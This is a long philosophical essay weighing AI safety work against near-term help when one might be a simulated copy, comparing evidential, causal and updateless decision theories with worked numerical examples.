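*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far CDT with SIA matches the policy that is best when chosen in advance. One of its examples is a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he decides at random whether to put a million dollars in the closed box. On tails, he simulates the chooser and puts the million in only if the simulated chooser leaves the other box, which holds $1,000.

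Judged in advance, leaving the $1,000 raises the chance of the million from 25 to 75 percent, an expected gain of $500,000 for a cost of $1,000, or 500 to 1. A follower of CDT who uses the counterpart of SIA assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulated chooser, whose choice causes the box to be full or empty. She weighs a third of a million dollars against two thirds of $1,000, which is again 500 to 1. With SSA, the probability of being simulated is 1/4, and the ratio is 333 to 1.

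Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown this for cases where the only things that depend on the chooser are exact copies of her. In those cases, a chooser who follows CDT with SIA-like beliefs could always accept the policy that looks best in advance, though there may be others she could accept too. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to things that are merely correlated with the chooser, as long as the dependence is smooth.

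This method can require strange beliefs. Suppose a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, who will choose twice and forget the first time, and whose choices depend on hers in a complicated way. She can model each of the twin's choices as the twin simulating her three times and following the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulations in all, so she should think there is only a 1 in 7 chance that she is the real woman and not a simulation. The method can fail when a tiny change in one person's policy causes a sudden jump in another's.

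### Whether counting copies twice is a mistake

With safety work at 10,000 units, all four combinations favour it, so the disagreement has no practical effect. It would matter if safety work were worth less to the original. At 500 units, someone choosing in advance for everyone still prefers safety work, by 500 to 100.9, but a follower of EDT who uses SIA values safety work at 500 and near-term help at 991, and so gives near-term help. CDT with SSA makes the opposite mistake. At 50 units, someone choosing in advance prefers near-term help, by 100.9 to 50, but a follower of CDT who uses SSA values safety work at about 45 and near-term help at 1, and so does safety work.

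A series of bets makes the complaint about EDT and SIA sharper. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a version that the philosopher Rachael Briggs published in 2010. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on heads and loses slightly less than $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. If she follows EDT and uses SIA, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, and expects to win the second bet twice if the coin landed tails. Two thirds of $10 equals one third of $20, so the small margins lead her to accept. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. She would turn down the second bet if she followed CDT with SIA or EDT with SSA.

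*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the conclusion that this combination of EDT and SIA must be wrong. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, then under EDT she should commit to refusing the second bet, and she loses nothing by using SIA afterwards. If she can't commit herself, then once she is awake she no longer sees the bet as she did on Sunday. She should do what looks best given her current belief that tails is likely.

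The essay also calls it odd to choose a rule for self-location by its effect on decisions, because how likely a person is to be simulated is a question about the world. If followers of EDT had to use one rule and followers of CDT another, a person unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her beliefs about the world to match her opinions about how to act. She would have to adjust them again if she became more selfish, because the double counting arises only for people who care about what their copies achieve.

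This defence applies well to the simulation case, where nobody ever occupies the Sunday position. The original and her copies were never a single person who could have made a commitment for them all. A follower of EDT who finds SIA convincing on other grounds can therefore accept the ratio of 10 without breaking any earlier plan. Followers of UDT will still say 99, since they act on the best policy even if nobody was ever in a position to choose it. The two groups disagree about counterfactual mugging for the same reason.

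### Whether a thousand copies count a thousand times

So far, we have counted each simulated beneficiary as much as an unsimulated one. But if the simulations are nearly identical, the people helped by near-term work in them are nearly identical too, and some would say that having the same experience occur a thousand times is not a thousand times as good as having it occur once.

Suppose the simulations certainly exist, everyone chooses alike, and each duplicate of a benefit counts for a fraction *w* of the first. Near-term help is then worth 1 + 999*w* units. If *w* is 1, safety work is worth ten times as much as near-term help, as before. If *w* is 0.1, it is worth about 99 times as much, and if *w* is 0, it is worth 10,000 times as much, as if there were no simulations. Discounting duplicates favours safety work because, as Tomasik says, the long future probably contains a greater variety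 of minds than a thousand reruns of one century.

Averaging has a similar effect. Armstrong shows that a Beauty who cares about the average winnings of her two selves, rather than the total, pays only £1/2 for the coupon, because a second identical gain leaves the average unchanged. A person who averaged near-term help over all the copies would count it as 1 unit, no matter how many simulations there were.

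Tomasik thinks duplicates should count in full. He relies on his own intuition and on an argument Bostrom made in 2006. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. If only the first occurrence mattered, nobody could cause pain or pleasure that counted, and torturing someone would make the world no worse. This is a strong argument against a *w* of exactly 0, but a weaker one against counting duplicates for something less than the first.

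It is also unclear what makes two people duplicates. The same program running on two laptops on opposite sides of the world behaves identically, but it runs on different matter in different surroundings. Tomasik also expects most simulations to differ in small ways. A brain can usually tolerate one neuron firing at a slightly different moment, so two people could differ in such details and still make the same decisions. The correlation argument would still apply to them, although they would not be exact duplicates. But he concedes that someone who discounts duplicates might also discount near-duplicates and may not find his argument very convincing.

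A second reason to give simulated people less weight is how hard they are to pick out. In the message about the prisoner and his copies, Dai was attacking a view called UDASSA. It combines a "universal distribution", which gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can specify, with a rule for self-location. The program has to describe a universe and then locate one observer in it. Each additional bit in the shortest such program halves the observer's weight. Some people treat this weight as the probability of being that observer, and others as a measure of how much the observer matters.

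Tomasik considers the moral version. A program might locate a person on the original Earth by her place in the order of human births on the planet where the civilization began. To locate a simulated copy, it would also need to specify the computer and the simulation on that computer. Telling 999 simulations apart takes about 10 bits, which divides each copy's weight by 1,024. All 999 copies together then weigh about as much as the original. In the example, near-term help by everyone would be worth about 2 units instead of 1,000, and safety work would be about 5,000 times better.

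But that calculation leaves safety work at 10,000 units, when the same penalty should also apply to the people that work protects. Picking out one person in a future of 10^52 people takes about 173 bits. If each person needs an address that long, all of them together may count for no more than one person who is easy to locate. Tomasik concludes that we would need detailed calculations to tell which option the penalty favours. The address lengths also depend on the programming language, and the view doesn't specify which one to use.

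Doubts about whether simulated people are conscious raise a similar problem. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are should reduce the value of near-term help in simulations to about a tenth. But Tomasik expects most minds in the far future to be digital too, including many outside any simulation of the past. If those minds feel nothing, safety work also loses most of its value.

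## Whether simulated people are similar enough to the original ones

The calculations so far use a single correlation, *r*, for every pair of people, original or simulated. But simulators might find it much easier to make their simulations match one another than to match a past they know only from incomplete records. A simulated person could then infer a lot from her own choice about the choices of other simulated people, but very little about the original person's choice.

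### Physics, lost records and drift

To make an exact copy of the original person, a simulator would have to get her brain and surroundings exactly right. Simulating matter particle by particle probably takes hardware containing many times as much matter, and Bostrom calls simulating the whole universe at that level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. Even some small systems may be too hard to simulate this way. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, cites a 2017 finding by Ringel and Kovrizhin that simulating one form of the quantum Hall effect, an electrical phenomenon, would be exponentially difficult.

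Bostrom's less computationally demanding simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. When someone looks through an electron microscope, the simulators generate a plausible image. If she notices a mistake, they edit her brain or go back a few seconds and run the scene again, though someone still had the wrong experience in the first run. Even if nobody notices anything wrong, a simulated person could choose differently from the original, because the image she sees may differ from the one the original saw.

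Simulated people's brains might also work differently from the originals'. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik considers whether human decisions depend on quantum effects that would take too much computing power to simulate. Simulators could then grow real brains and feed them a virtual world, or use simulated brains that need less computing power but don't behave quite like human ones. He suspects that a person with such a simplified brain still couldn't tell that she was simulated. She would then be unsure whether she was the original or the simulated person, even though she wasn't the kind of copy the correlation argument requires.

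Lost history is probably a bigger obstacle than physics. Books, films and letters record the outline of a period, and simulators would have to invent the rest. Their reconstruction could resemble a film in which the public events are accurate but most of the private conversations are made up. Many of the characters might never have existed, and those who did would have personalities pieced together from surviving evidence. Simulators who wanted to relive their own youth would have better material, but few people alive today can count on being one of those simulators.

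Small errors in a simulation also grow over time. If a simulated couple conceives a child a moment later than the original couple did, they have a different child, who has a different career. The further back a simulation begins, the fewer of its later inhabitants will match people in the historical record.

Researchers already try to reconstruct individuals from records, on a much smaller scale, by building "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the participants and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20. (This correlation is across participants and is different from *r*.) The twins' answers also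 varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from their own humans' by 0.25 on average, but by only 0.175 from those the same model gave without any personal information.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older language models fill in a personality questionnaire as specific people, after giving the models those people's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models often stayed close to the middle of the scale for people with extreme scores. This could matter for safety work, since people who devote their careers to the distant future may well be unusual.

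Language models that read about a person are a poor guide to what a mature civilization could do with simulated neurons. The results for digital twins are also mixed. An earlier study that Peng and colleagues cite built twins from two-hour interviews, and the twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. But even a mature civilization could easily face the problem that reconstructing people from patchy records requires some general method for filling the gaps, and everyone reconstructed by that method will share traits that their originals lacked.

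### Steering events back to the record

Simulators studying a particular history may want to keep events close to the record, and one way they might do so is by steering people's circumstances. If the record shows that a certain lecture led someone to take up safety work, the simulators can make sure that her simulated counterpart attends it. This helps the correlation argument under EDT, FDT and UDT alike, because if the counterpart thinks like the original, giving her the same considerations makes her more likely to reach the same conclusion by the same route.

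The simulators could also steer the decision itself, by changing her mind or by discarding any run in which she departs from the record. Her act would then match the original's even if the two women thought differently. Suppose their ways of thinking are unrelated and each would do safety work with probability 0.5 if left alone. Suppose also that the simulators force a match 60 percent of the time. If the simulated woman does safety work, the probability that the original did it is 0.8, and if she doesn't, it is 0.2. So *r* is 0.6, and a follower of EDT values safety work at 6,004 units.

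A follower of FDT values safety work at only 10 units, for the chance that she is the original. If a simulated woman's reasoning had favoured near-term help, the simulators might have overruled her, but the original's choice would have been the same. As in the termite case, the match between their choices is good news that the chooser does nothing to bring about. Even under EDT, she may get this news before she chooses. If the simulators work by giving her an inclination towards safety work, and she notices it, her choice tells her little more about the original.

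Forced matches also make near-term help less valuable. If the simulators replace her decision 60 percent of the time, her own reasoning determines what she does only 40 percent of the time, so the good she does in her own world falls from 1 unit to about 0.4.

Simulators can steer a simulation to match history only where they know what happened. Records of wars and elections are likely to survive, but the reasons a little-known researcher changed jobs may not. So for most people, steering would shape the world around them more often than it would shape their decisions.

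### Different books on the shelf

Even careful simulators will get small things wrong. They are unlikely to know which books stood on a particular shelf in 2026, so the simulated owner of the room will probably see different titles from those the original owner saw.

A woman who sees these exact books can't safely conclude that she is the original on the grounds that future simulators would have guessed others, because a simulated woman could reason in the same way about her own books and would be wrong. Suppose a machine scans a scientist and creates nine simulations of her, perfect except for the random specks of light that people see in their visual field. She would be silly to conclude from one speck that she was the unsimulated scientist. Yet if she knew that all the simulations were of squid-like people with tentacles, her human arms would seem to be excellent evidence that she was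 not simulated, and it is hard to say why arms should count if specks do not. Perhaps the best answer is that she can't rule out a slightly different world, in which simulators happened to invent exactly the specks, books or arms that she sees.

The books raise a separate problem for the correlation argument. Two women looking at different shelves have different inputs. If we take UDT literally, even one different title would mean they were carrying out different entries of the policy, and one entry could change without the other. That standard can't be right, because it would also separate the identical twins in green and red hats, who obviously reach their decisions in the same way.

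A better standard is whether the difference affects the person's reasoning. If a simulator replaces a novel with a cookbook, that doesn't affect a choice between safety work and near-term help, but adding a book about the dangers of AI that the original never read could affect it greatly. So a person can learn something about her own case without knowing anything about simulators, by asking whether she would have made the same choice with other books, other friends and a different home town.

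### Agreement on large decisions

Two people can match neuron by neuron, in what they say and do from one moment to the next, in their major decisions, or only in how they weigh one particular question. Tomasik's definition of a copy allows for differences in the neurons, and Oesterheld requires only that opponents be "sufficiently similar". Simulators can meet a looser standard with less computation, but it is then harder to tell whose decisions are correlated, and FDT has no agreed method for working that out.

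In an online exchange about simulating the past, one participant objected that the copies might all make the same decisions while the originals made different ones. The other replied that different versions of a person might occasionally choose different words, but would agree on major life decisions. People forget most of what they said a few years ago, so a simulation could get those details wrong without much consequence. The exchange concerned the decision whether to support building simulations of the past, which is about as important as choosing a career. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because copies could agree with one another on a major decision and still differ from the original.

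Major decisions are in some ways easier to simulate accurately, because they are more likely to leave a record and often rest on lasting values instead of a passing mood. But people also agonise over major decisions because the reasons are nearly balanced, and a chance conversation may then decide the result.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose a woman has not yet worked out which option her reasons favour and thinks each equally likely. The original and her copies share these reasons, and each follows them with probability *q*. Otherwise, some accident of her own life leads her to the other option. Two of them then choose alike with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)² and differently with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so

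*r* = (2*q* − 1)².

Under EDT, safety work is worth about 8,100 units if the reasons prevail 95 percent of the time (*r* = 0.81), but only about 110 if they prevail 55 percent of the time (*r* = 0.01). So even the most important decision of someone's life can provide almost no evidence about what the original decided.

### One correlation with the original, another among the copies

If simulated copies can agree with one another while differing from the original, the example needs two correlations. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between the original and any copy, and *r*₂ the correlation between any two copies.

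Only the original's safety work achieves anything, so the value of safety work depends only on *r*₁. It is worth 10 + 9,990*r*₁ units.

Near-term help depends on both. With probability 1/1,000 the chooser is the original, who produces 1 unit herself and adds 999*r*₁ through the copies. With probability 999/1,000 she is a copy, who produces 1 unit herself, adds *r*₁ through the original and adds 998*r*₂ through the other copies. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

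value of near-term help = 1 + 1.998*r*₁ + 997.002*r*₂.

| *r*₁ (with the original) | *r*₂ (among copies) | Safety work | Near-term help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9,001 | 900 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,005 | 899 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,009 | 899 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 898 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5,005 | 251 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,009 | 11 | 90 |

If *r*₂ is 0.9, near-term help is better than safety work when *r*₁ is below about 0.09. When *r*₁ is zero, near-term help is roughly 90 times better, even though the original's future is unchanged.

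In the last two rows the copies are as poor as before, but their errors are independent. One copy's choice is then evidence about another's only because it is evidence about the original's. If both options are equally likely initially, *r*₂ is *r*₁ squared. Safety work does better here than with perfect copies, because near-term help loses most of the multiplication that perfect copies gave it. As long as neither correlation is close to zero, the ratio is roughly 10 × *r*₁/*r*₂.

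Poor copying favours near-term help only if the copies share the same errors. They probably would if one civilization ran them all with the same records and software, much as digital twins stay close to the model behind them. The errors would be more independent if many civilizations used different methods, or if researchers deliberately varied the starting conditions. Simulators can also run far more rough simulations than detailed ones with the same resources. If a few standard programs produce most of the rough ones, *r*₂ could be high and *r*₁ low for most simulated people.

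Tomasik considers a case in which all the simulated people run one algorithm and all the unsimulated people run another. He finds that safety work keeps its full advantage over near-term help if the chooser is equally likely to be running either algorithm. In the example, safety work is worth half of 10,000, or 5,000 units, and near-term help is worth half of 1 plus half of 999, or 500 units, so the ratio is again 10. The formulas above, with *r*₁ at 0 and *r*₂ at 1, give about 0.01 instead.

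They differ because the formulas involve the double counting that critics object to when followers of EDT use SIA. Tomasik's even odds avoid it, but they are hard to defend as a belief about where one is, and he calls the approach naive. If half the simulators switched to slightly different software, there would be three algorithms instead of two, and the chooser's probability of being the original would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the number of simulated people had not changed. Someone who follows EDT and sets her odds by counting people has to accept that a low *r*₁ can reverse the ranking.

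### One person or everyone who reasons alike

The example follows one woman and her copies, but other people in the original civilization would have faced the same choice. Suppose there were 100 of them, each with 999 copies, and each original's safety work was worth 10,000 units.

If the chooser's decision is perfectly correlated only with those of her own original and copies, she compares 10,000 units with 1,000. If all 100 originals and all their copies reason alike and make the same choice, she compares 1,000,000 units with 100,000. Both amounts are 100 times larger, but their ratio is still 10.

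The million units are the work of 100 original people, who contributed 10,000 each. A simulated person who counts the whole group's work has no larger share of it than her original had. Her original could have counted the same million, since her colleagues reasoned as she did. Comparing the group's million with the 1,000 units of near-term help from one woman and her copies would wrongly make safety work look a thousand times better. Her own 10,000 units make it ten times better.

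Counting the group matters if the value of safety work isn't proportional to the number of people doing it. If 100 people get in one another's way and together achieve only 300,000 units, the average share is 3,000 and the ratio falls to 3. If a project needs at least 50 people to succeed, someone who decides independently of the others may add nothing by joining, while a group that decides together can make it succeed.

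Group correlation also requires less accuracy from the simulators. A simulated woman whose biography is mostly invented may be a poor match for any one person but still reason somewhat as many of the originals did. If her correlation with each of the 100 originals is 0.1, safety work is worth about 100,000 units to her, ten times what it would be worth if she matched a single original perfectly. If her correlation with each of the nearly 100,000 other simulated people is also 0.1, near-term help is worth about 10,000 units. If the simulators' shared methods raise the correlation among simulated people to 0.9, near-term help is worth about 90,000 units, only slightly less than safety work.

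Whether we count one person or the whole group can matter most for prominent people. Tomasik suggests that simulators may find the rich and powerful more useful and entertaining to simulate than ordinary people. Suppose one of the 100 people has 9,999 perfect copies instead of 999, and her safety work is worth no more than anyone else's. If she considers only herself and her copies, safety work and near-term help are each worth 10,000 units. If all 100 people and their copies choose together, safety work is worth 1,000,000 units and near-term help 109,000, so safety work is about nine times better.

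## What is left if the simulation has no original

Simulators could run a history that never happened, whose people were not copies of anyone. The first step of the correlation argument, that the original civilization contained people who faced the same choice, would then be false. Even if a simulated woman's choice closely matched those of other simulated people, she could learn nothing from it about anyone whose safety work had protected a long future.

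*Our Reality* supposes that our world is a simulation of this sort, run by a paperclip maximizer, the usual name for a powerful AI whose goal has no value to anyone else. The AI expects to meet rivals as it spreads through space and wants to know what they will be like. It therefore simulates many histories, none of which has to be real. In each one, living things evolve and build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, and the paperclip maximizer looks at what they have built.

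The choices of people in such samples might still be correlated with those of unsimulated people. A simulator who wants to predict real rivals needs the invented civilizations to resemble real ones, so someone in a sample may reason as some unsimulated people do when advanced AI is about to arrive. Oesterheld relies on weak correlations of this kind, with many minds that are far from exact copies. But a world invented for a game needn't resemble any real one, and people in a world with altered physics might face problems that no unsimulated person has ever had.

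### Copies that exist only in simulations

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines a simulated world with physical laws that no unsimulated universe has, or with miracles added by the simulators. A person there could have many simulated copies and almost no unsimulated ones. The rare unsimulated copies would include "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance out of random matter and have no civilization to protect. Tomasik concludes that such cases make near-term help more valuable relative to work on the far future. In the example, removing the original leaves 999 people whose safety work is worth nothing and whose near-term help is worth 999 units.

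Conversely, an original may have no exact simulated copies if human brains are too hard to simulate accurately. With one original and no such copies, safety work is worth 10,000 units and near-term help is worth 1.

Tomasik also considers simulated people who differ from every unsimulated person and from one another, but who all believe they are unsimulated. A person in this situation has no copies, so she learns nothing about anyone else from her own choice. She also can't tell whether she is simulated. Tomasik gives her the same chance of being unsimulated as a follower of CDT would, which is 1 in 1,000 in the example. Safety work is then worth 10 units and near-term help 1, as on the causal view.

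### Acting for the possibilities that contain an original

In a LessWrong discussion about what, if anything, is wrong with the simulation argument, AynonymousPrsn123 worried that the physics and even the logic of a simulated world may be nothing like those outside it (*All of AynonymousPrsn123's Comments + Replies*). A participant called quila replied that there may be no unsimulated copies of us, but that we can still have the best impact in the possibilities where there is at least one. Another, called the gears to ascension, gave up on influencing worlds too strange to understand, and compared this to accepting that one can't do much about dying in the next three seconds.

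But we can safely ignore a possibility only if every option does equally well in it. In a short simulation with no original, near-term help still relieves someone's pain, while safety work does nothing. So we should count the possibilities with no original, and the result depends on how likely they are.

Suppose we know that 999 simulated people exist and all choose alike, but we don't know whether the original exists. Someone who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) adds up what everyone achieves. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT), here combined with the self-indication assumption (SIA), counts only her own effects.

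| Chance that the original exists | Safety work (UDT) | Near-term help (UDT) | Safety work (CDT) | Near-term help (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 999.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 999.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 999 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 999 | 0 | 1 |

Both prefer safety work as long as the chance that the original exists is above about 10 percent. If safety work were worth a million units to the original, a chance above about 0.1 percent would be enough.

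Quila's reply resembles Vassar's advice to act like Napoleon, and in this example both lead to the same choice. But following Vassar means betting that you are the original, while quila's reply requires only that the original exists. A woman who is nearly certain that she is simulated, on evidence the original could also have had, can therefore accept quila's reply without hoping that she is the original. But she has to accept the correlation argument's claim that her choice is correlated with the original's. If the two choices are unrelated, her only remaining reason for making hers is the small chance that she is the original.

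Quila also gives a reason to think that the chance of an original is not tiny. Arguments like Bostrom's rely on a vast unsimulated world with room for an enormous number of simulations, and a vast world is more likely than a small one to contain unsimulated people like us, though quila allows that it might have different physics. The unsimulated world could instead be small, with a single alien civilization running a single simulation in which people seem to see a vast universe, but then there would be little reason to expect to be simulated.

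AynonymousPrsn123 objected that simulators could have hundreds of other purposes, and described one that would make safety work backfire. In this scenario, humans outside the simulation have a friendly AI that simulates earlier eras. Because some historical information is lost, the simulations differ slightly from the real past, and in some of them people fail to make AI safe. The humans outside end those simulations and replace them with paradises, so people inside could produce more happiness by building dangerous AI on purpose. But we can just as easily imagine simulators who reward civilizations that make AI safe, and without evidence for either story, there is little reason to act on one of them.

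### Why Dai gave more weight to his simulated copies

In 2010, Dai suggested acting mostly as if the original were the only copy. About 15 years later, he had come to think, for four reasons, that influencing the multiverse (the collection of all universes) through his simulated copies was about as important as influencing unsimulated universes.

The first is that universes with far more computing power than ours probably exist, so more simulations contain Dai than he had thought. Someone asked why he believed this and said it was hard even to know which universes to include. Dai agreed and called his claim a best guess.

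He had also realized that simulators may have many motives besides interest in their ancestors. They might be curious about aliens or about what kinds of superintelligence exist across the multiverse, or they might be looking for philosophical ideas. They might want entertainment or act out of altruism. They might also be engaged in acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Most of these motives don't require the simulators to copy anyone's actual history, which is a problem for the correlation argument.

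His third reason is that he has been fortunate in ways that seem to him more likely if he is in a simulation. This seems the weakest of the four reasons, since some unsimulated people are also very lucky, and it supports his conclusion only if simulators tend to choose or create lucky people.

Finally, Dai thinks that our civilization is doing badly. He considers it more likely than he did in 2010 that humanity will go through the transition to advanced AI blindly, with key decision makers paying no attention to important philosophical and strategic ideas. That lowers the value of trying to influence the unsimulated world, which reduces the 10,000 units in the example. If they fell to 1,000, safety work would only tie with near-term help. But the same facts could support the opposite conclusion, because one more person may make a greater difference when few people pay attention to a problem.

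Dai now thinks and writes for possible simulators as well as for people here. He hopes that some simulators will benefit from his ideas or find them interesting, even if people here largely ignore them. To match the 10,000 units from the original's safety work, each of the 999 copies in the example would have to achieve about 10 units through the simulators, and nobody knows whether that is realistic. But someone who writes about AI can address both audiences with the same essay, so they can give more weight to simulators without giving up safety work. Giving simulators more weight provides less support for safety work that they could learn nothing from, such as persuading one company to delay a product.

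### Simulations with long futures of their own

Safety work still counts without an original if the simulation itself has a long future. A person who does this work in such a simulation protects the future of her own world, so even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would count the benefit.

Suppose there is no original, but two of the 999 simulations run long, like the long ones in Tomasik's illustration, and each has a future a fifth as valuable as the original's would have been. Safety work is then worth 2,000 units in each of those two, or 4,000 in total, while near-term help is worth 999 units across all the simulations. Even if only one simulation ran long, and its future was a tenth as valuable as the original's, safety work there would be worth 1,000 units, slightly more than near-term help in all 999.

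Tomasik's guess is lower, at about a hundredth for all simulated far futures together, which would make safety work worth only 100 units in the example. But on his own inputs, far-future work was ten million times better than near-term help. A hundredth of that is still 100,000 times better, provided that simulated futures are as intense and as easy to influence as real ones. So on his figures, far-future work is still better even if only simulated people can do it, as long as some people like us are in the long simulations.

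The number of long simulations that can exist is limited. If simulated civilizations run simulations of their own, each level has less computing power than the one above. Unlimited nesting would quickly become impossible. According to a passage that Tomasik quotes, if every simulation contained a million more, there would be 10^96 of them after 16 levels, ten thousand times the number of bits of information available in the real universe.

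Unlimited computing power might remove this limit, but Tomasik points out that civilizations inside long simulations would probably run short simulations, which would then contain most copies of any person. He also considers aliens who simulate civilizations like ours. If we were an especially popular subject, the simulated futures we could influence might be larger than the real one, but he sees no reason to expect that.

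Long simulations support safety work in particular, since people in them would have the same reasons as unsimulated people to protect their future.

### Helping the simulators

A short-lived simulation could also matter because of what its creators learn from it. If they run it for research, its inhabitants might help them discover something and so have effects far beyond their own world. Tomasik finds this a weak reason to act differently, and raises four objections:

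- Simulators who want to learn about the universe would do better to ask advanced AI systems than to create a world of primates, only a fraction of whom do research.
- If they want to see how civilizations develop, the inhabitants help them whatever they do.
- One simulation among a great many adds little information, much like one response in a survey of 5,000 people.
- The simulators' values may be opposed to ours, in which case we might not want to help them.

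The survey comparison is less convincing if many of the simulated people reason alike, because one person who changes her answer would then change many responses at once. A simulator might sample civilizations to find out what superintelligences they build, and the whole sample would look different if people like us usually made AI safe. The simulator might then expect better neighbours and treat the real ones differently. In that case, safety work would have an effect that near-term help lacks. But the benefit depends on the simulator responding well to this information, and a paperclip maximizer could just as easily use it to exploit its neighbours.

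Tomasik's first objection also applies to Dai's plan of writing for simulators. A civilization that can simulate people has probably solved most of the technical problems they are working on. Philosophy may be different, because no experiment reveals a philosophical mistake, and a civilization could become very powerful while still making one. That is a reason to write good philosophy in general, but it is a reason to do safety work only where that work raises questions the simulators have not answered.

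Other writers think of simulators as judges. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argues that strong agents, who might be in a simulation that tests how they behave, have a reason to protect weak ones. It advises treating weaker agents kindly, including unfortunate people, weaker countries and animals. This is a reason for good conduct in general, and for someone choosing between causes, it supports near-term help at least as much as safety work.

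### Leaving for a larger universe

Before he changed his mind about his copies, Dai (2018) looked in *Beyond astronomical waste* for sources of value greater than anything our universe could hold. "Astronomical waste" refers to the good lives that a civilization could have created with the universe's resources but did not. Dai started from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a physical reality. If so, many simulations of our universe probably exist, including some in universes with far more computing power, and the inhabitants of those simulations might be able to get out.

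Dai, who posts as Wei_Dai, lists five ways this could happen. The inhabitants could exploit a flaw in the computer running the simulation or in the psychology of the simulators. The simulators could also let them out for moral reasons, as part of an acausal trade, or for practical reasons, such as wanting someone to talk to. Our decisions might also influence beings who never simulate us, if those beings can work out by reasoning what we will do.

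Dai would leave this work to a future superintelligence descended from us, not to people today. It would first decide whether it was wise. It would then use part of our universe's resources to look for larger universes that our decisions affect, and work out what to do about them. Dai asks whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging and says he isn't sure. He adds that he is only proposing to reach a position from which someone could find out the right thing to do.

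*Beyond Astronomical Waste* argues that a civilization could lose most of the available value through a philosophical mistake, such as failing to notice that it could affect larger universes or misjudging the value of unfamiliar beings there. Dai therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps up with their other abilities, and which help users correct philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to their views. Work that only prevents extinction would also help, but less directly.

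None of this requires an original, since a simulated civilization that got out would affect the larger universe directly. But it would usually have to survive long enough to build the superintelligence that Dai has in mind. In a short-lived simulation, the simulators have a reason to stop at about that point, because the simulation starts to need more computing power. A paperclip maximizer that only wanted to see what kind of superintelligence people build would know by then, and would have little reason to let a rival out.

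## Whether the original civilization's fate is already settled

Most versions of the correlation argument assume that the simulators are descendants of the original humanity. Someone who believes this about her own world should also believe that the original civilization survived the arrival of advanced AI, whatever she does next, because it had to survive to leave descendants who could run simulations. If safety work is valuable mainly because it makes survival more likely, choosing it can't be good news about survival, since she already believes the civilization survived.

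### The past is a smaller problem

This objection is easily confused with the complaint that the original made her choice long ago. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* suggests that a decision occurring in several places at different times can control what happens after each occurrence, but nothing before the earliest one. The suggested rule applies both to the whole person and to her decision algorithm, a much smaller part of her that occurs far more often.

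By that rule, the simulated woman's decision can still bear on whether the original civilization survived. The decision first occurred in the original woman's head, and her civilization survived or went extinct afterward. Both events are in the simulated woman's past, but a twin can likewise learn something on Friday by reading off the choice that a stored program would have made on Monday.

The settled-fate objection is about what the chooser knows. If she didn't know who was simulating her, her choice could still change her estimate of whether the original civilization survived. Once she learns that its descendants are the simulators, she knows that it survived, so her choice can no longer change her estimate.

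### Choosing after seeing the money

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, because the chooser can see the million before she decides whether to leave the $1,000. A follower of EDT who sees the million takes both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence that the million is there. Taking both would only be evidence that the predictor had made a mistake. The predictor foresees this choice and leaves the second box empty, so followers of EDT almost never see the million.

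A follower of UDT leaves the $1,000, because the policy of doing so is what makes the million likely to be there.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer still, because survival is at stake. A woman is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 once she is there. Once she arrives, she is safe and he can't force her to pay. Followers of EDT and CDT would keep the money, so the driver leaves them in the desert. A follower of UDT would pay, so he rescues her. A person whose simulators are the original's descendants is like the hitchhiker in the city, since she too learns that someone survived before she makes the choice that survival depended on.

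*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers how a follower of EDT might still leave the $1,000. She might commit herself before looking, or she might be unsure which copy she is. If the predictor works by simulating her, then when she sees a full box she may be in that simulation, where her choice determines what goes into the real box. With an ancestor simulation, by contrast, the original's choice affects survival. The chance that we are the original therefore leaves survival partly open, though that chance may be small.

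### What survival is worth under each theory

Suppose that if the original and all her copies do safety work, the original civilization's chance of survival rises from 50 to 60 percent, and that survival is worth 100,000 units. Safety work is then worth 10 percent of 100,000, or 10,000 units, the value used throughout. Suppose also that the civilization runs 999 copies of the original if it survives and none if it dies out.

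Suppose 1,000 civilizations are in this position. If everyone does safety work, 600 survive and run 599,400 copies. If everyone gives near-term help instead, 500 survive and run 499,500 copies. A follower of UDT compares the two policies and finds that safety work saves 100 more civilizations, which is worth 10 million units, or 10,000 for each of the 1,000 originals.

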